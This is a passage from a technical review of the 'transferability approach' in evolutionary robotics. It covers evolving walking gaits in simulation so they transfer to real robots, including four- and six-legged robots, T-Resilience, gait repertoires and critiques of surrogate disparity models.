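Koos, Mouret and Doncieux also found that performance on the real robot fell as evolution went on. This is the most direct evidence for the conflict, because it suggests that selection for simulated distance moved the population away from gaits that worked on the robot. Stopping the search early might be a simple remedy, but the right moment to stop depends on the robot, and finding it requires robot tests.

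Other parts of the evidence fit a simpler explanation. The simulated landscape has four main peaks, and only one overlaps with the real peak. If all four were equally easy to find, a search that settled on one at random would choose the right one about a quarter of the time, roughly matching the three of ten baseline controllers that transferred. The baseline's low success rate could therefore be bad luck in a landscape with misplaced peaks, without any tendency for the gaits that perform best in simulation to be the ones simulated least accurately. The decline during evolution is harder to explain this way, because picking a peak at random gives no particular reason to expect worse performance on the robot as the search continues.

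The longest walking distances in simulation and in reality are both about 1,500 mm. If evolution had found gaits that exploit impossible physics, like the robots that bounce off the simulated floor, the simulated optimum should be well above the real one. The simulator seems to give roughly the right maximum distance for this robot, but for the wrong combinations of posture and swing. Such errors can still make a search fail badly, but they look more like ordinary inaccuracy than like a flaw that gives the robot free energy.

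The strength of the conflict between simulated fitness and transferability seems to depend on the task. With the transferability approach, simulated fitness was 3% below the baseline's in the maze and 30% below it for the walker. Some of the walker's 30% gap comes from runs that ended below what was possible, since the best trade-off was only 12.5% below the baseline's average. The conflict on this robot is therefore real but probably milder than the averages suggest.

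It is less clear how far results from two parameters on one robot apply to other robots. The map is about as complete as such evidence can be, since it covers the whole space of controllers, but every controller in that space moves its legs once a second and ignores its sensors. The experiment can't show what happens when a controller corrects itself as it walks, or whether faster steps would transfer worse, although the 2010 paper predicted problems with rapid, unstable movement.

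The conflict also depends on both the robot and the simulator. A better model of foot contact might move the simulated peaks closer to the real one, which would reduce the conflict for the same robot. More parameters would give a search more ways to exploit simulation errors, but might also let it find more gaits that work well without exploiting them. A two-parameter map can't show which effect would be larger. The experiment shows that the conflict can ruin most controllers evolved in simulation, but not that it is the main cause of the reality gap in general.

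### Differences between published accounts

Later papers by members of the same group report different numbers for this experiment. The table lists each account's figures for the search and the distances, with the simulated distance first.

| Account | Simulated controllers per run | Simulation-only baseline | Transferability approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koos, Mouret and Doncieux | about 4,000 | 1,294 / 411 mm | average 906 / 848 mm, best 1,132 / 1,099 mm |
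| Mouret and colleagues | about 8,000 | 1,294 / 411 mm | "very similar" in both |
| Cully and Mouret | 200,000 | 1.29 / 0.41 m | 1.19 / 1.09 m |
| Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis | not given | differ by more than 100% | differ by less than 10% |

The account by Cully and Mouret is the most misleading, because it compares the baseline's average with a single controller from the transferability approach, which it calls "the obtained solution." A reader would conclude that the approach made the robot walk 2.7 times as far. The ratio between the two average distances is 2.1. The ratio between the two best controllers' distances is probably close to 1, since at least one baseline controller walked more than 800 mm.

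The figures also differ slightly from those for the journal paper's best trade-off. The real distance of 1.09 m is 1,099 mm with the last digit dropped, but the simulated distance is given as 1.19 m instead of 1.13 m. This looks like a copying error, and it makes the match between simulation and reality appear worse than it was.

The 200,000 simulated evaluations probably come from the maze experiment, where that was the maximum per run. If so, the summary overstates the computing needed for the walker by a factor of about fifty.

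The short introduction by Mouret and colleagues gives the number of generations as 200, while the journal paper gives 100. It also describes a fixed schedule of robot tests instead of a diversity threshold, and describes the local search as stochastic gradient descent. These differences may be simplifications for a teaching text or details of a different version of the program. Both papers report the same baseline distances, so they appear to share at least those runs.

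A more important difference is in the statistics. The short introduction reports that the transferability approach had the best real fitness with p ≤ 0.006, which reads as strong evidence that it beat every other method. The journal paper reports much weaker evidence against the robot-based methods, with p < 0.1. Someone who reads only the introduction would get too favorable an impression of this comparison, which matters most to an engineer who already has a robot to test on.

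The percentages from Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis agree with the journal paper if they are shares of the real distance. The average simulated distance is 7% above the average real distance with the transferability approach and 215% above it with the baseline. As a share of the simulated distance, the baseline's gap would be only 68%, and the gap could not exceed 100% for any robot that walks forward.

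## Other robots, and how many robot tests were needed

The four-legged walker has two parameters and one simulator, so a method that works on it could still fail on a more complicated robot. Koos and colleagues tested the approach on a six-legged robot with 18 motors, which they damaged so that the simulator no longer matched it. They called their version T-Resilience, short for transferability-based resilience.

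### A six-legged robot that loses a leg

The robot carries a simulation of its own undamaged body, which Koos and colleagues call its self-model. If the robot walks a much shorter distance than the self-model predicts, something has probably broken, and the search for a new gait starts. The method doesn't try to find out what broke, but keeps the old self-model and treats it as an inaccurate simulator of the damaged robot. Gaits that depend on the broken part do badly in robot tests, so the search then predicts a high disparity for similar gaits.

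Each leg has one motor that swings it forward and back and two that raise and lower it. The last two motors get the same command, which keeps the lower part of the leg vertical. The command is

γ(t) = α × tanh(4 × sin(2π(t + φ)))

where α is the size of the movement and φ its timing within a one-second cycle. The tanh flattens the tops and bottoms of the sine wave, so each motor holds still for much of the cycle and the robot has time to steady itself. With two commands per leg and two numbers per command, a controller has 24 parameters. They allow anything from walking on four legs to the tripod gait of insects, in which three legs push while the other three swing forward.

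Fitness is the forward distance in three simulated seconds. A linear support vector machine predicts the disparity from the leg contacts. Koos and colleagues left its learning settings at the software's defaults. A population of 100 controllers evolves with 25 robot tests, and one more test is used for the controller selected at the end.

They compared this with three other ways to recover. Local search starts from a random controller, changes its parameters at random, and keeps the change if the on-board camera measures a longer distance. The policy gradient method tests 15 random variations of the current controller, then shifts each parameter in the direction that went with longer distances. Self-modeling, which follows earlier work by Josh Bongard and colleagues on a starfish-shaped robot, first tries to diagnose the damage. The robot makes single-leg movements and measures how its body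 tilts, and evolution searches for the leg lengths and dead motors that would explain the tilts. Evolution then searches for a gait in the corrected simulation.

The table gives the distance in centimetres that the robot covered in three seconds. The hand-designed gait is a tripod gait for the intact robot. The other columns are medians of five runs, calculated from the differences between medians that Koos and colleagues report.

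| Damage | Hand-designed gait | T-Resilience, 25 tests | Local search, 25 tests | Local search, 50 tests | Policy gradient, better of two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 76 | 17 | 31 | 23 |
| Middle leg without power | 26 | 61 | 27 | 28 | 27 |
| Front leg shortened | 25 | 45 | 16 | 27 | 16 |
| Hind leg lost | 0 | 30 | 21 | 28 | 14 |
| Middle leg lost | 15 | 65 | 19 | 23 | not run |
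| Middle and front legs lost | 10 | 45 | 27 | 35 | not run |

With a middle leg missing, the robot recovered more than 80% of its original speed. On the intact robot, T-Resilience started from random controllers and found a gait that performed as well as the hand-designed one.

Self-modeling produced no working gait in any of the four cases where Koos and colleagues tried it. Its median results ranged from 29 cm backward to 19 cm forward, and the better of its two variants reached 12 cm on the undamaged robot. A full run took about 250 minutes. Koos and colleagues attributed the failures to models that often didn't match the robot's actual body and to the reality gap, which affected gaits evolved only in simulation.

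### How far to trust the comparison

T-Resilience's advantage over local search depends on whether the methods are given equal numbers of tests or equal time. After equal numbers of tests, T-Resilience was ahead in every case, with real doubt only about the lost hind leg (p = 0.15). Local search spends less time computing, so it can run about 50 tests in the 20 minutes that T-Resilience takes. At equal time, T-Resilience's lead was clear for the intact robot and for both kinds of damage to a single middle leg, but not statistically significant for the shortened front leg (p = 0.15) or the lost hind leg (p = 0.55). The paper's text describes the difference for the two lost legs as significant, but its table of tests gives p = 0.063.

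Five runs per method are too few to settle much when two methods perform similarly. Even if every T-Resilience run beats every run of a rival, the p-value can't fall below 0.008. Against the hand-designed gait, which has no spread of its own, the minimum is 0.0625. T-Resilience reached that minimum for every kind of damage because all five of its runs beat the gait each time.

The local search may also have been a weak baseline. Each of its steps changes more than half of the 24 parameters, while T-Resilience typically changes two or three. Local search is meant to improve a gait through small adjustments, so its steps should probably have been smaller.

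In preliminary experiments, Koos and colleagues also started the local search from the hand-designed gait, and on the intact robot this made no significant difference. That is surprising, because local search replaces its controller only when another one measures better, so a search that starts at 78 cm should end there or higher. The most likely explanation is that the on-board camera overestimated the distance of some gaits. Local search would accept such a gait and lose the good one. If so, part of T-Resilience's lead comes from its resistance to bad measurements. That resistance helps a robot working on its own, but the advantage would shrink with a better sensor.

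Koos and colleagues also didn't compare T-Resilience with a method that evolves varied gaits in the self-model, runs 26 of them on the damaged robot and keeps the best. T-Resilience returns the best of the 26 or so controllers that ran on the robot, so even without any learning it would get about 26 chances to find a good gait. The simpler method would need no surrogate model, and it might do well when the robot has lost a middle leg, since many gaits still work then.

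A T-Resilience run took a median of 19 minutes but used the robot for only 6.3 of them. The rest was computing on 16 processor cores, which faster computers would shorten. Local search needed 8.5 minutes of robot time, and the policy gradient method needed 10.8.

### Hundreds of gaits from 60 tests

A robot that can only walk forward isn't much use, and evolving a separate gait for every direction would multiply the number of tests. Cully and Mouret instead evolved a repertoire of gaits at once on a similar six-legged robot, using a method called TBR-Evolution. They measured disparity as the distance between where the simulated robot and the real one ended up after three seconds. The search ran for 3,000 generations, with one test on the real robot every 50 generations, for a total of 60 tests.

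Five runs each produced 352 to 394 gaits in about two and a half hours. Cully and Mouret then divided the area around the robot into 30 regions and ran the gait with the best predicted transferability from each. The median distance between a gait's real and simulated endpoints was 13.5 cm. These gaits cover only 20 to 60 cm, so the error is large for steering a robot through a door. Some of it comes from the on-board camera and looseness in the joints.

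For comparison, they used the transferability approach to evolve a single gait for reaching a target 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. It took 8 to 14 tests to achieve similar accuracy. A repertoire of 30 checked gaits took 60 tests, so each gait needed only two, four to seven times fewer than the single gait.

Cully and Mouret claim a reduction by a factor of about 25. They estimate that 100 to 150 of the gaits in a repertoire are usable, which would mean about half a test per gait. This estimate assumes that the untested gaits are as good as the tested ones, but the tested ones had the best predictions in their regions. Identifying the usable gaits among the 375 would also require running them, which takes far more than 60 tests.

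### A humanoid, and a robot with legs and wheels

Walking on two legs is harder to transfer than walking on six, because a small irregularity in the step can make the robot fall. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues (2013), in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, applied the approach to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot. Its controller is a central pattern generator, a set of equations that imitates the circuits animals use to walk and produces a steady rhythm from few parameters. The search optimized predicted transferability together with several walking objectives computed only in simulation. Cully and Mouret list this work among the approach's successes and say that no robot on the list needed more than 25 tests.

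Adapting a robot with its own self-model is an older idea than T-Resilience. *Online discovery of locomotion modes for wheel-legged hybrid robots* (Koos and Mouret, 2011) used it for robots with both legs and wheels. Mouret and colleagues describe the result as a fast adaptation method that does most of the optimization in a simulation of the robot's body, but they don't give a distance or a number of tests for it.

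### The same method without a robot

The approach needs a fast evaluation that is partly wrong and a slow one that is accurate. The slow evaluation can also be done in simulation. In ProGAb, the generalization method of Pinville and colleagues, it consists of runs in different contexts, 180 of them in the letter maze.

Every method was allowed 3.8 million simulated runs in the maze. ProGAb used 2 million for single runs and 1.8 million for slow evaluations of one controller per generation. In 14 of 20 searches, it produced a controller that solved at least 150 of the 180 contexts, after a median of 420,000 runs, about a third of what the method based on Jakobi's principle needed. Evaluating every controller in all 180 contexts succeeded only once, because it used up the allowed runs in 110 generations.

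In the ball-collecting task, ProGAb's best controllers collected a median of 2.23 balls in new contexts, three times as many as controllers evolved with Jakobi's principle. This is good evidence that combining the objectives works for problems other than the reality gap, and that the surrogate model can predict something quite different from a simulator's errors.

The ProGAb results provide little evidence about searching with few tests. Each generation takes 380 runs, so the median successful search had made about 1,100 slow evaluations by the time it succeeded. No robot could supply that many measurements for ProGAb to learn from, and the six-legged robot had only 25 tests.

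### Counting the robot tests

The next table lists the number of robot tests in one run of each experiment. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux report an average of six for the maze. For the four-legged walker, Cully and Mouret give 11, and Mouret and colleagues say "about 10."

| Experiment | Parameters of the controller | Inputs to the prediction | Robot tests per run | Robot tests for the methods compared |
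|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in the maze | 35 | 6 | 6 on average | Simulation only: 1 |
| Four-legged walker | 2 | 3 | 11 | Simulation only: 1; local search: 10; fitness surrogates: about 10; evolution on the robot: 20 |
| Six-legged robot, one gait | 24 | about 600 | 25 | Local search: 25 or 50; policy gradient: 30 or 60; self-modeling: 11 or 25 |
| Six-legged robot, repertoire | 24 | about 600 | 60 | Search for one gait: 8 to 14 at similar accuracy |
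| DARwIn-OP humanoid | – | – | at most 25 | – |
| ProGAb, letter maze | varies | full record of sensors and motors | none (10,000 slow simulations) | none |

All these test counts are far below the thousands that evolution on a robot needs. The tests also involved little walking. The four-legged robot walked for under two minutes per run, the six-legged one for 75 seconds, and the repertoire took three minutes of walking.

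But the counts don't measure the same thing. In the maze, the search stopped at the first success, so six is the number of tests it took to succeed. For the four-legged walker, the diversity threshold limited the tests, so 11 depends on where the experimenters set it. For the six-legged robot, Koos and colleagues, and later Cully and Mouret, fixed the test schedule in advance, which gave 25 and 60 tests. Ten tests might have been enough when a middle leg was dead. The table shows how many tests these searches used. When the result was good, that number is an upper limit on how many they needed.

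### What the count leaves out

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tuned the diversity and disparity thresholds by hand. Correcting a bad disparity threshold requires no new robot tests, since it only affects the final choice, but a bad diversity threshold that wasn't caught in simulation means running the search again with new tests. The count of 11 tests per run includes only the tests in the successful run, not those in any earlier attempts.

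Choosing the features by hand can also increase the number of robot tests needed. On a new robot with an unfamiliar simulator, the first choice may well be wrong, and the experimenter would find out only after running a set of tests with it.

Building the simulator also takes work. Cully and Mouret matched their simulated robot to the real one in the mass of each body part and the behavior of the motors, which have to be measured. A method that works directly on the robot needs no simulator. If a robot already has a simulator, this work is already done, and the self-model of a six-legged robot can be reused after every later breakage.

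The motion capture system that tracked the four-legged robot is expensive and limits the robot to one room. The six-legged robot learned using its own camera, so T-Resilience better shows what a robot could do unaided. A person still had to return the robot to its starting point, however. Cully and Mouret mention this manual repositioning as a limitation of their own work.

The number of preliminary trials is the hardest to estimate. Koos and colleagues tried other ways to choose controllers for testing, other measures of diversity, and other starting points for every method before they settled on the final versions. They say the whole comparison tested about 4,000 different controllers on the real robot, but that figure seems to cover only the reported runs, not the preliminary tests. T-Resilience used 750 tests (six conditions, five runs per condition and 25 tests per run), local search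 1,500, the policy gradient method 1,200 and self-modeling 500, for a total of 3,950.

Other methods need tuning too. Local search has a step size and the policy gradient method has a number of variations, and someone could spend weeks tuning either. But the transferability approach has more parts to set up, and its main selling point is that it needs few tests. The first success on a new robot will probably take several times as many tests as the table lists.

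### More parameters or more features?

If the number of tests grew quickly with the number of controller parameters, the approach would stop being useful on complicated robots, where it is most wanted. The table doesn't show such growth. The maze robot has 35 parameters and needed six tests, while the walker has two and used eleven. However, the robots, their tasks and their stopping rules all differ, so the comparison proves very little.

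A better argument comes from how the method works. The surrogate model takes simulated behavior as input, so adding a parameter doesn't add an input. Evolution has to search a larger space, but it does so in the simulator, where runs are quick. The policy gradient method, by contrast, has to learn each new parameter on the robot itself. Even there, learning time is only loosely related to the number of parameters. In earlier experiments that Koos and colleagues survey, learning took two hours on a robot with 5 parameters in one case and 72 in another.

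The search needs good predictions only for the behaviors in its current population, so the tests don't have to cover every combination of feature values. If they did, the number of features would, by the same argument, matter a great deal. Testing a behavior in every combination of lower and upper halves of the features would take 8 tests for the walker, 64 for the maze robot, and more than anyone could run for the six-legged robot. None of the experiments with more than three features came near that many tests.

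The six-legged robot's 600 inputs also contain much less than 600 independent pieces of information. A gait repeats every second, so a three-second record contains roughly the same pattern three times. And the simulator computes the entire record from 24 parameters, so the gaits can't differ in more than 24 independent ways, however long the record is. Extra features therefore add little new information when there are few parameters. When there are many parameters and few features, as in the maze, the amount the surrogate model has to learn depends on the features, and it can't learn anything they leave out.

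The results from the damaged robot suggest that neither number is the main factor. All six conditions used the same parameters, inputs and tests, yet the results ranged from 30 cm to 76 cm. After the loss of a middle leg, the self-model is wrong mostly about gaits that use that leg, and a linear model can capture this by raising a few coefficients. After the loss of a hind leg, the balance of the whole body changes, so gait failures can't be traced to one leg. About half the tests in that case tipped the robot over and gave the model no data. The method needs more tests when it is harder to describe where the simulator goes wrong.

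The breadth of the search also matters. The repertoire used the same number of parameters and the same kind of input as T-Resilience, with more than twice as many tests. Even so, Cully and Mouret found gaps in the area the robot could reach, where the search had no gait that was predicted to transfer. They attributed this to the tests giving the model too little information. Finding gaits for every direction requires learning about whole regions of behavior that a search for one fast gait can ignore.

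A controller with more parameters could need more robot tests, since it can move the robot in more ways and so run into more kinds of simulator error. The robots in these experiments also differ in other ways, so the results don't isolate this effect. The four-legged walker would be a good robot to test it on, because it has already made 5,500 runs for a map and the extra runs would be manageable. Its controller could be given four parameters and then eight, for instance by letting the front and rear legs swing by different amounts, with the same three features throughout. Comparing the number of tests at which the real distance stops improving would then show how many more tests the added parameters require.

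## When the learned prediction of mismatch was wrong

A search that uses only a few robot tests depends on the predictions it makes from them, but checking those predictions on a robot takes many more tests. For the four-legged walker, measuring the true disparity of all 40 controllers in one final population would take 40 tests, nearly four times as many as the search used. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux therefore checked the predictions without a robot.

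### Two simulators and no robot

They repeated the walking experiment with an accurate simulator in place of the real robot and a crude one in place of the simulator. The search evolved gaits in the crude simulator and ran a controller in the accurate one whenever the method required a robot test. They could then run every controller on the final Pareto front in the accurate simulator and compare each controller's true disparity with the predicted one.

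The best gaits covered close to 14,000 mm in the crude simulator and 1,300 to 1,400 mm in the accurate one. If the runs lasted ten seconds, as they did on the robot, the small kit robot moved at about a person's walking speed in the crude simulator. A search on simulated distance alone would end up with gaits for which about nine tenths of the distance came from simulator error.

| Tests in the accurate simulator | Correlation between predicted and true disparity | Normalized error |
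|---|---|---|
| About 25 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| About 45 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation between the predicted and true values, and 0 would mean no linear relation. At 0.76, the model is useful but often wrong. If predicted and true disparities both followed bell curves, the model would rank two randomly chosen controllers correctly about 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is only a rough guide, because real disparities are much more lopsided than a bell curve. The normalized error is most useful for comparing versions of the method with one another.

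Adding about 20 tests reduced the error by 12% but left the correlation slightly lower. The review article *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes incremental real-world tests as improving the accuracy of the disparity model. That is at most weakly true of this version of the method. One probable reason is that the model compares gaits by only three features, so it cannot distinguish two gaits that share all three, however many tests are added.

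These accuracy figures come from one simulator standing in for reality, and none of them was measured on a physical robot. There are several reasons to expect lower accuracy on hardware:

- The real walker had 11 tests per run, less than half of the smaller number in the check.
- A simulator normally gives the same result each time it runs the same controller, while a real robot does not.
- The worst errors were probably easier to spot in the check. Any gait that covered much more than 1,400 mm in the crude simulator had to be wrong, and distance is one of the model's three inputs. On the real robot, the best distances in simulation and reality were both about 1,500 mm, so the misleading gaits did not stand out in this way.

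The large gap between the two simulators may also have raised the correlation. If a Pareto front runs from gaits that shuffle to gaits that cover 14 metres, a model can get a good correlation just by separating the absurd gaits from the plausible ones. The final gait is chosen from the plausible ones, and the correlation over the whole front doesn't show how well the model ranks those.

### Good gaits look worse and bad gaits look better

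The model overestimated low disparities and underestimated very high ones. This is almost unavoidable with inverse distance weighting, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the measured disparities.

Suppose three tests gave disparities of 0.3, 1 and 8. An untested gait with a true disparity of 0.05 gets a prediction of at least 0.3, and one with a true disparity of 30 gets at most 8. Most predictions fall further inside this range because every test has some weight. A gait at behavioral distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 from the three tests, in that order, gets a prediction of 0.62, about twice the disparity of its nearest neighbor. If the distances are instead 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the prediction is 7.3.

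This compression does little harm to the search itself. A gait with a true disparity of 30 and a predicted disparity of 7.3 still scores very badly, and NSGA-II uses only the order of the values to decide which controllers dominate others. The overestimates at the low end matter more because they affect the final choice of controller. A disparity threshold of 0.5 excludes the gait predicted at 0.62, even if the robot would have reproduced it almost perfectly. An experimenter who sets the threshold from measured disparities will tend to set it too low for predicted ones.

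A more worrying error is to predict a disparity of 0.4 for a gait whose true disparity is 3. Selection makes such errors more common among the winners than in the population as a whole, because a controller whose disparity the model underestimates has an advantage over an equally fast one whose disparity it gets right. Mouret and colleagues object that learned models of fitness create a reality gap of their own, and this objection also applies to the model of disparity. Its gap is probably smaller, because controllers must also perform well in a physics simulator, but evolution will exploit errors in the prediction as readily as errors in the simulator.

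### Predictions for unfamiliar gaits

Two more weaknesses follow from the formula. They are deductions, not experimental results.

Until the second test, all controllers have the same predicted disparity, so only simulated fitness and diversity affect selection. In the journal version, this phase should be short, because the varied starting population will usually supply another controller to test in the next generation.

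In T-Resilience, evolution runs longer without any information about transferability. Koos and colleagues run 40 generations between tests, and their support vector machine returns a constant when it has only one example to learn from. The model therefore can't guide the first 40 generations, or about 4,000 simulated controllers. The second controller tested comes from a population that evolved for speed in a simulation of an intact robot. If the robot tips over in the first test, the model has no data until the second.

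The other weakness is that for behavior unlike anything tested so far, the prediction is close to the plain average of the measured disparities. That average depends only on the gaits the robot has already tried, not on the new one. If eight tests gave 0.2 and two gave 5, the average is 1.16. If all ten gave 0.2, the prediction for any new gait is exactly 0.2, even for a gait that launches the simulated robot into the air.

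A new way of exploiting the simulator can look acceptable just because earlier tests went well. It is also likely to have high simulated fitness, so it may enter the Pareto front at once.

The formula can even make an exploit look better as it becomes more extreme. Suppose that disparity rises with body height, and that three tested gaits have normalized heights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and disparities of 1, 2 and 3. A person who saw those numbers would expect about 5 at a height of 0.4. Inverse distance weighting works out as follows:

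| Height of the new gait | Prediction | What the trend suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (already tested) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 11 |

Beyond the highest leap tested, the predicted disparity falls while the true disparity probably keeps rising. If leaping higher also increases the simulated distance, a higher leap in this range scores better than a lower one on both objectives.

The diversity threshold is the main safeguard, because a gait that differs enough from those already tested qualifies for a robot test. But the algorithm picks at random among the controllers that qualify, so it may not test a particular exploit right away. It may never test one that appears in the last few generations, although the experimenters could still select that exploit as the final controller.

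During the search, the diversity objective rewards controllers for behaving differently from those already tested, which is sensible while more tests remain. The final choice ignores diversity, so unfamiliar behavior is neither rewarded nor penalized. A more cautious experimenter could penalize it by considering only controllers within a certain behavioral distance of a tested one.

### A bad reading and its neighbors

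Inverse distance weighting is an exact interpolator, so its predictions match every measurement, including misleading ones from runs in which the robot stumbled.

Suppose a gait that normally transfers well catches a foot during its test and gets a disparity of 4. An untested gait is 0.05 away from it and 0.3 away from two other tested gaits, which each got a disparity of 0.2. The untested gait's predicted disparity is 3.8, because the two more distant tests have little weight in the prediction.

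Adding a small constant to each squared distance reduces this effect. With a constant of 0.05, the same prediction is 2.4, and the prediction for the gait that stumbled no longer has to equal 4. But the method then also discounts accurate warnings. Testing the same gait twice and averaging the results would be more informative, but it uses up a test.

Noise probably raises measured disparities more often than it lowers them. A single stumble is enough to produce a large disparity for a gait that was simulated accurately, while a poorly simulated gait would have to match the simulation by chance at many of the 200 recorded moments to get a small one. A chance match is more likely in T-Resilience, which compares only one distance at the end of the run, because a gait that slips at first and then lurches forward can still cover the predicted distance.

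### Variants that did worse

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux also tried several changes to the method, and none worked as well as the standard version. The clearest failure was a version that compared gaits by the simulated robot's whole path over time instead of by the three features. Its error started at 0.72, higher than the standard version's 0.43, and rose to 1.13 with more tests.

The distance between whole paths is probably a poor measure of how similar two gaits are, even though a path contains much more information than three numbers. If two gaits each cover 100 cm and move the legs in almost the same way, but the second heads off at an angle of 30 degrees, they finish 52 cm apart. A gait that shuffles 60 cm straight ahead finishes only 40 cm from the first, so this measure treats the first gait as more similar to the shuffle than to the gait with nearly the same leg movements. Body height,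 which separates walks from leaps, varies by only a few centimetres, so it has little effect on the distance when paths differ by half a metre.

That accounts for a high error, but a rising one is harder to explain. The error may have risen because disparity has no upper limit. When the behavioral distances carry little information, each prediction is close to an arbitrary average of past measurements, and every further test can add a huge value to that average. More data can then make the predictions worse. The general claim in *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* should therefore be limited to models that compare designs in a way related to why they fail.

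A second change did the reverse, using features where the standard version uses paths. It measured disparity as the difference between the features of the simulated and real runs, instead of comparing their distances from the start at 200 moments. Features can miss most of what went wrong. If a robot gets stuck for five seconds and then catches up, its final distance is right, and its average height may be too. The measured disparity would be low, and the model would learn that gaits of this type transfer well. Detail therefore seems to help when comparing a simulated run with the corresponding real one, since the two should match moment by moment, and to hurt when comparing two different gaits, which have no reason to match in that way.

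The method also did worse without its diversity objective. Diversity had not helped the simulation-only baseline on the real robot, so the objective probably helps mainly by making more robot tests possible. Without it, few gaits differ enough from those already tested to be tested themselves, and the predictions rest on a handful of early measurements.

The last change was to test whichever controller was most different, instead of a random one among those beyond the diversity threshold. Outliers in an evolving population are often controllers that a mutation has just ruined, such as a gait that spins on the spot or tips over. Testing them should give the most information per test, since the model has the least data on them, but evolution discards these controllers within a generation or two, so the information is of little use. A random choice among the qualifying controllers more often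 selects the kinds of gait that the search is developing.

This result seems at odds with the good results that Mouret and colleagues report on the real walker, since they also tested the individual most different from the others. The two rules for choosing tests may not be identical, since a controller can be unlike the rest of the population and still close to one the robot has already tried. The choice of tests may also have made little difference because there were two parameters and many good gaits to find.

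### Mispredictions on real robots

There is less evidence from hardware, and it is less direct. In Cully and Mouret's repertoire, which comes closest to a check, half of the gaits predicted to transfer best ended more than 13.5 cm from their simulated endpoints.

T-Resilience had its worst results after the six-legged robot lost a hind leg. Koos and colleagues write that the process needed several tests to find a function that steers the search away from all gaits that use the missing leg. Because the program ignored tests in which the robot tipped over, the model had only about a dozen measurements to learn from.

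Discarding the tests that ended in falls does more harm than discarding half the data at random, because falls tend to produce the largest disparities. When the robot tips over at the start, the disparity of a gait is roughly the whole distance it covered in simulation. Suppose that a dozen tests ended in falls that would each have counted as 60 cm and that the other dozen had an average disparity of 15 cm. The average over all of them would be 37.5 cm, but the model is trained only on the tests that average 15 cm. It then learns about unstable gaits from the few that happened to stay upright, and will tend to underestimate the disparity of the rest. Counting a fall as zero distance covered would have kept those tests in the data without using any more robot time.

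A dozen measurements are also very few for a model with about 600 inputs. Many different sets of coefficients fit them equally well, and the learning method picks a set with small coefficients, which spreads the predicted mismatch across everything the bad gaits had in common. If the gaits that failed all put the hind leg and a middle leg down at the same moments, both legs get higher coefficients, even if only the hind leg caused the failures. Good gaits that rely on the middle leg are then predicted to transfer poorly. Only a test of such a gait can correct this, and the algorithm picks its tests at random.

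The on-board camera is another source of error. Its readings for the hand-designed gait were off by 5 cm on average across the six conditions, half the disparity that Koos and colleagues allow in a transferable gait.

The support vector machine is less affected by such isolated errors than inverse distance weighting, because it doesn't have to fit every measurement exactly. But it can't smooth out errors that recur. If gaits that shake the body always make the camera underestimate the distance, the model learns to predict a large mismatch for them, and the search avoids them even when they work well.

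The predictions don't include sideways errors, because the disparity compares only forward displacement. The final gaits drifted 10 to 20 cm to the side in three seconds. Koos and colleagues attribute this mainly to a fitness function that doesn't reward straight walking, and warn against reading it as a weakness of the algorithm. That is fair for a robot that only has to move forward, but a low predicted disparity isn't enough to know where the robot will end up.

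It is hard to tell from the distances T-Resilience achieved how often its final prediction failed. The algorithm can fall back on the best gait from its earlier tests, so a run can end with a respectable distance even if the gait predicted to work best made the robot fall. Some of the reported distances may be due more to a lucky test in the middle of a run than to the final prediction.

Robots that fall easily, such as the humanoid of Oliveira and colleagues, should be the hardest case for any smooth predictor. Two gaits can be nearly identical in simulation, yet in reality one keeps the robot upright and the other makes it fall. If the robot has run only the first, inverse distance weighting predicts nearly the same low disparity for the second. A different learning method wouldn't help much unless the features measure how close the robot comes to losing its balance.

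Existing data are enough to properly test how accurate the surrogate model's predictions are on the real robot. The model could be fitted to 11 of the runs that Mouret and colleagues made to map the four-legged robot's performance, and its predictions compared with the rest. Repeating this with many different sets of 11 would show how much the result depends on which controllers were tested.

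## Avoiding a simulator's errors compared with correcting them

The transferability approach uses robot tests to predict which behaviors will differ between simulation and reality, and steers the search away from them. Even perfect predictions would not correct the simulator's errors. The same tests could be used to correct the simulator instead, and an engineer who can run only ten tests has to choose between the two uses.

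### The argument for avoidance

The argument that Mouret and colleagues make for avoidance rests on three premises:

- The simulator is reliable for some behaviors.
- Some of those behaviors do the task well.
- With few tests, it is easier to learn where the simulator is wrong than to learn how to correct it.

Mouret and colleagues argue that for many physical systems, it is possible to design a simulator that is accurate for some of the possible solutions. In support, they point out that physicists have studied the motion of rigid bodies since the 17th century. The engineer still has to supply the simulator, and one objection is that for some machines nobody can. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* studies robots made of materials that stretch and bend, to which rigid-body methods often don't apply. It concludes that even a design process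 that takes transferability into account is "fundamentally limited by the accuracy of the model tool." The map of 5,500 robot runs shows that a suitable simulator exists for one four-legged robot. For any other robot, the first tests give a rough check. If ten varied behaviors all have high disparities, there may be no reliable region for the search to move to.

Reliable behaviors, meaning those the simulator predicts accurately, may not do the task well. Mouret and colleagues expect the best simulated solutions to be fast, unstable movements that exploit unrealistic effects. They expect the best real solutions to be highly tuned too, and probably not simple and robust. The behaviors that a simulator gets right may therefore be mediocre. This does little harm if the robot only has to walk, because a slower gait still gets it there. But if the robot has to jump over a ditch and the simulator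 gets every take-off wrong, no reliable behavior will cross the ditch, and the search will return one that only walks up to it. Mouret and colleagues can answer this concern only with evidence from their own robot, which had many reliable gaits that also covered a good distance.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis give two reasons why avoiding a simulator's errors is easier than correcting them. Adding aerodynamics to a simulator that lacks them is hard, especially with data from about 20 robot runs. Many behaviors that exploit a simulator's errors are also easy to rule out, such as those in which the robot explodes or makes an impossible jump. Mouret and colleagues add that creating an algorithm that automatically designs a perfect simulator would be at least as hard as creating one that learns the best behavior.

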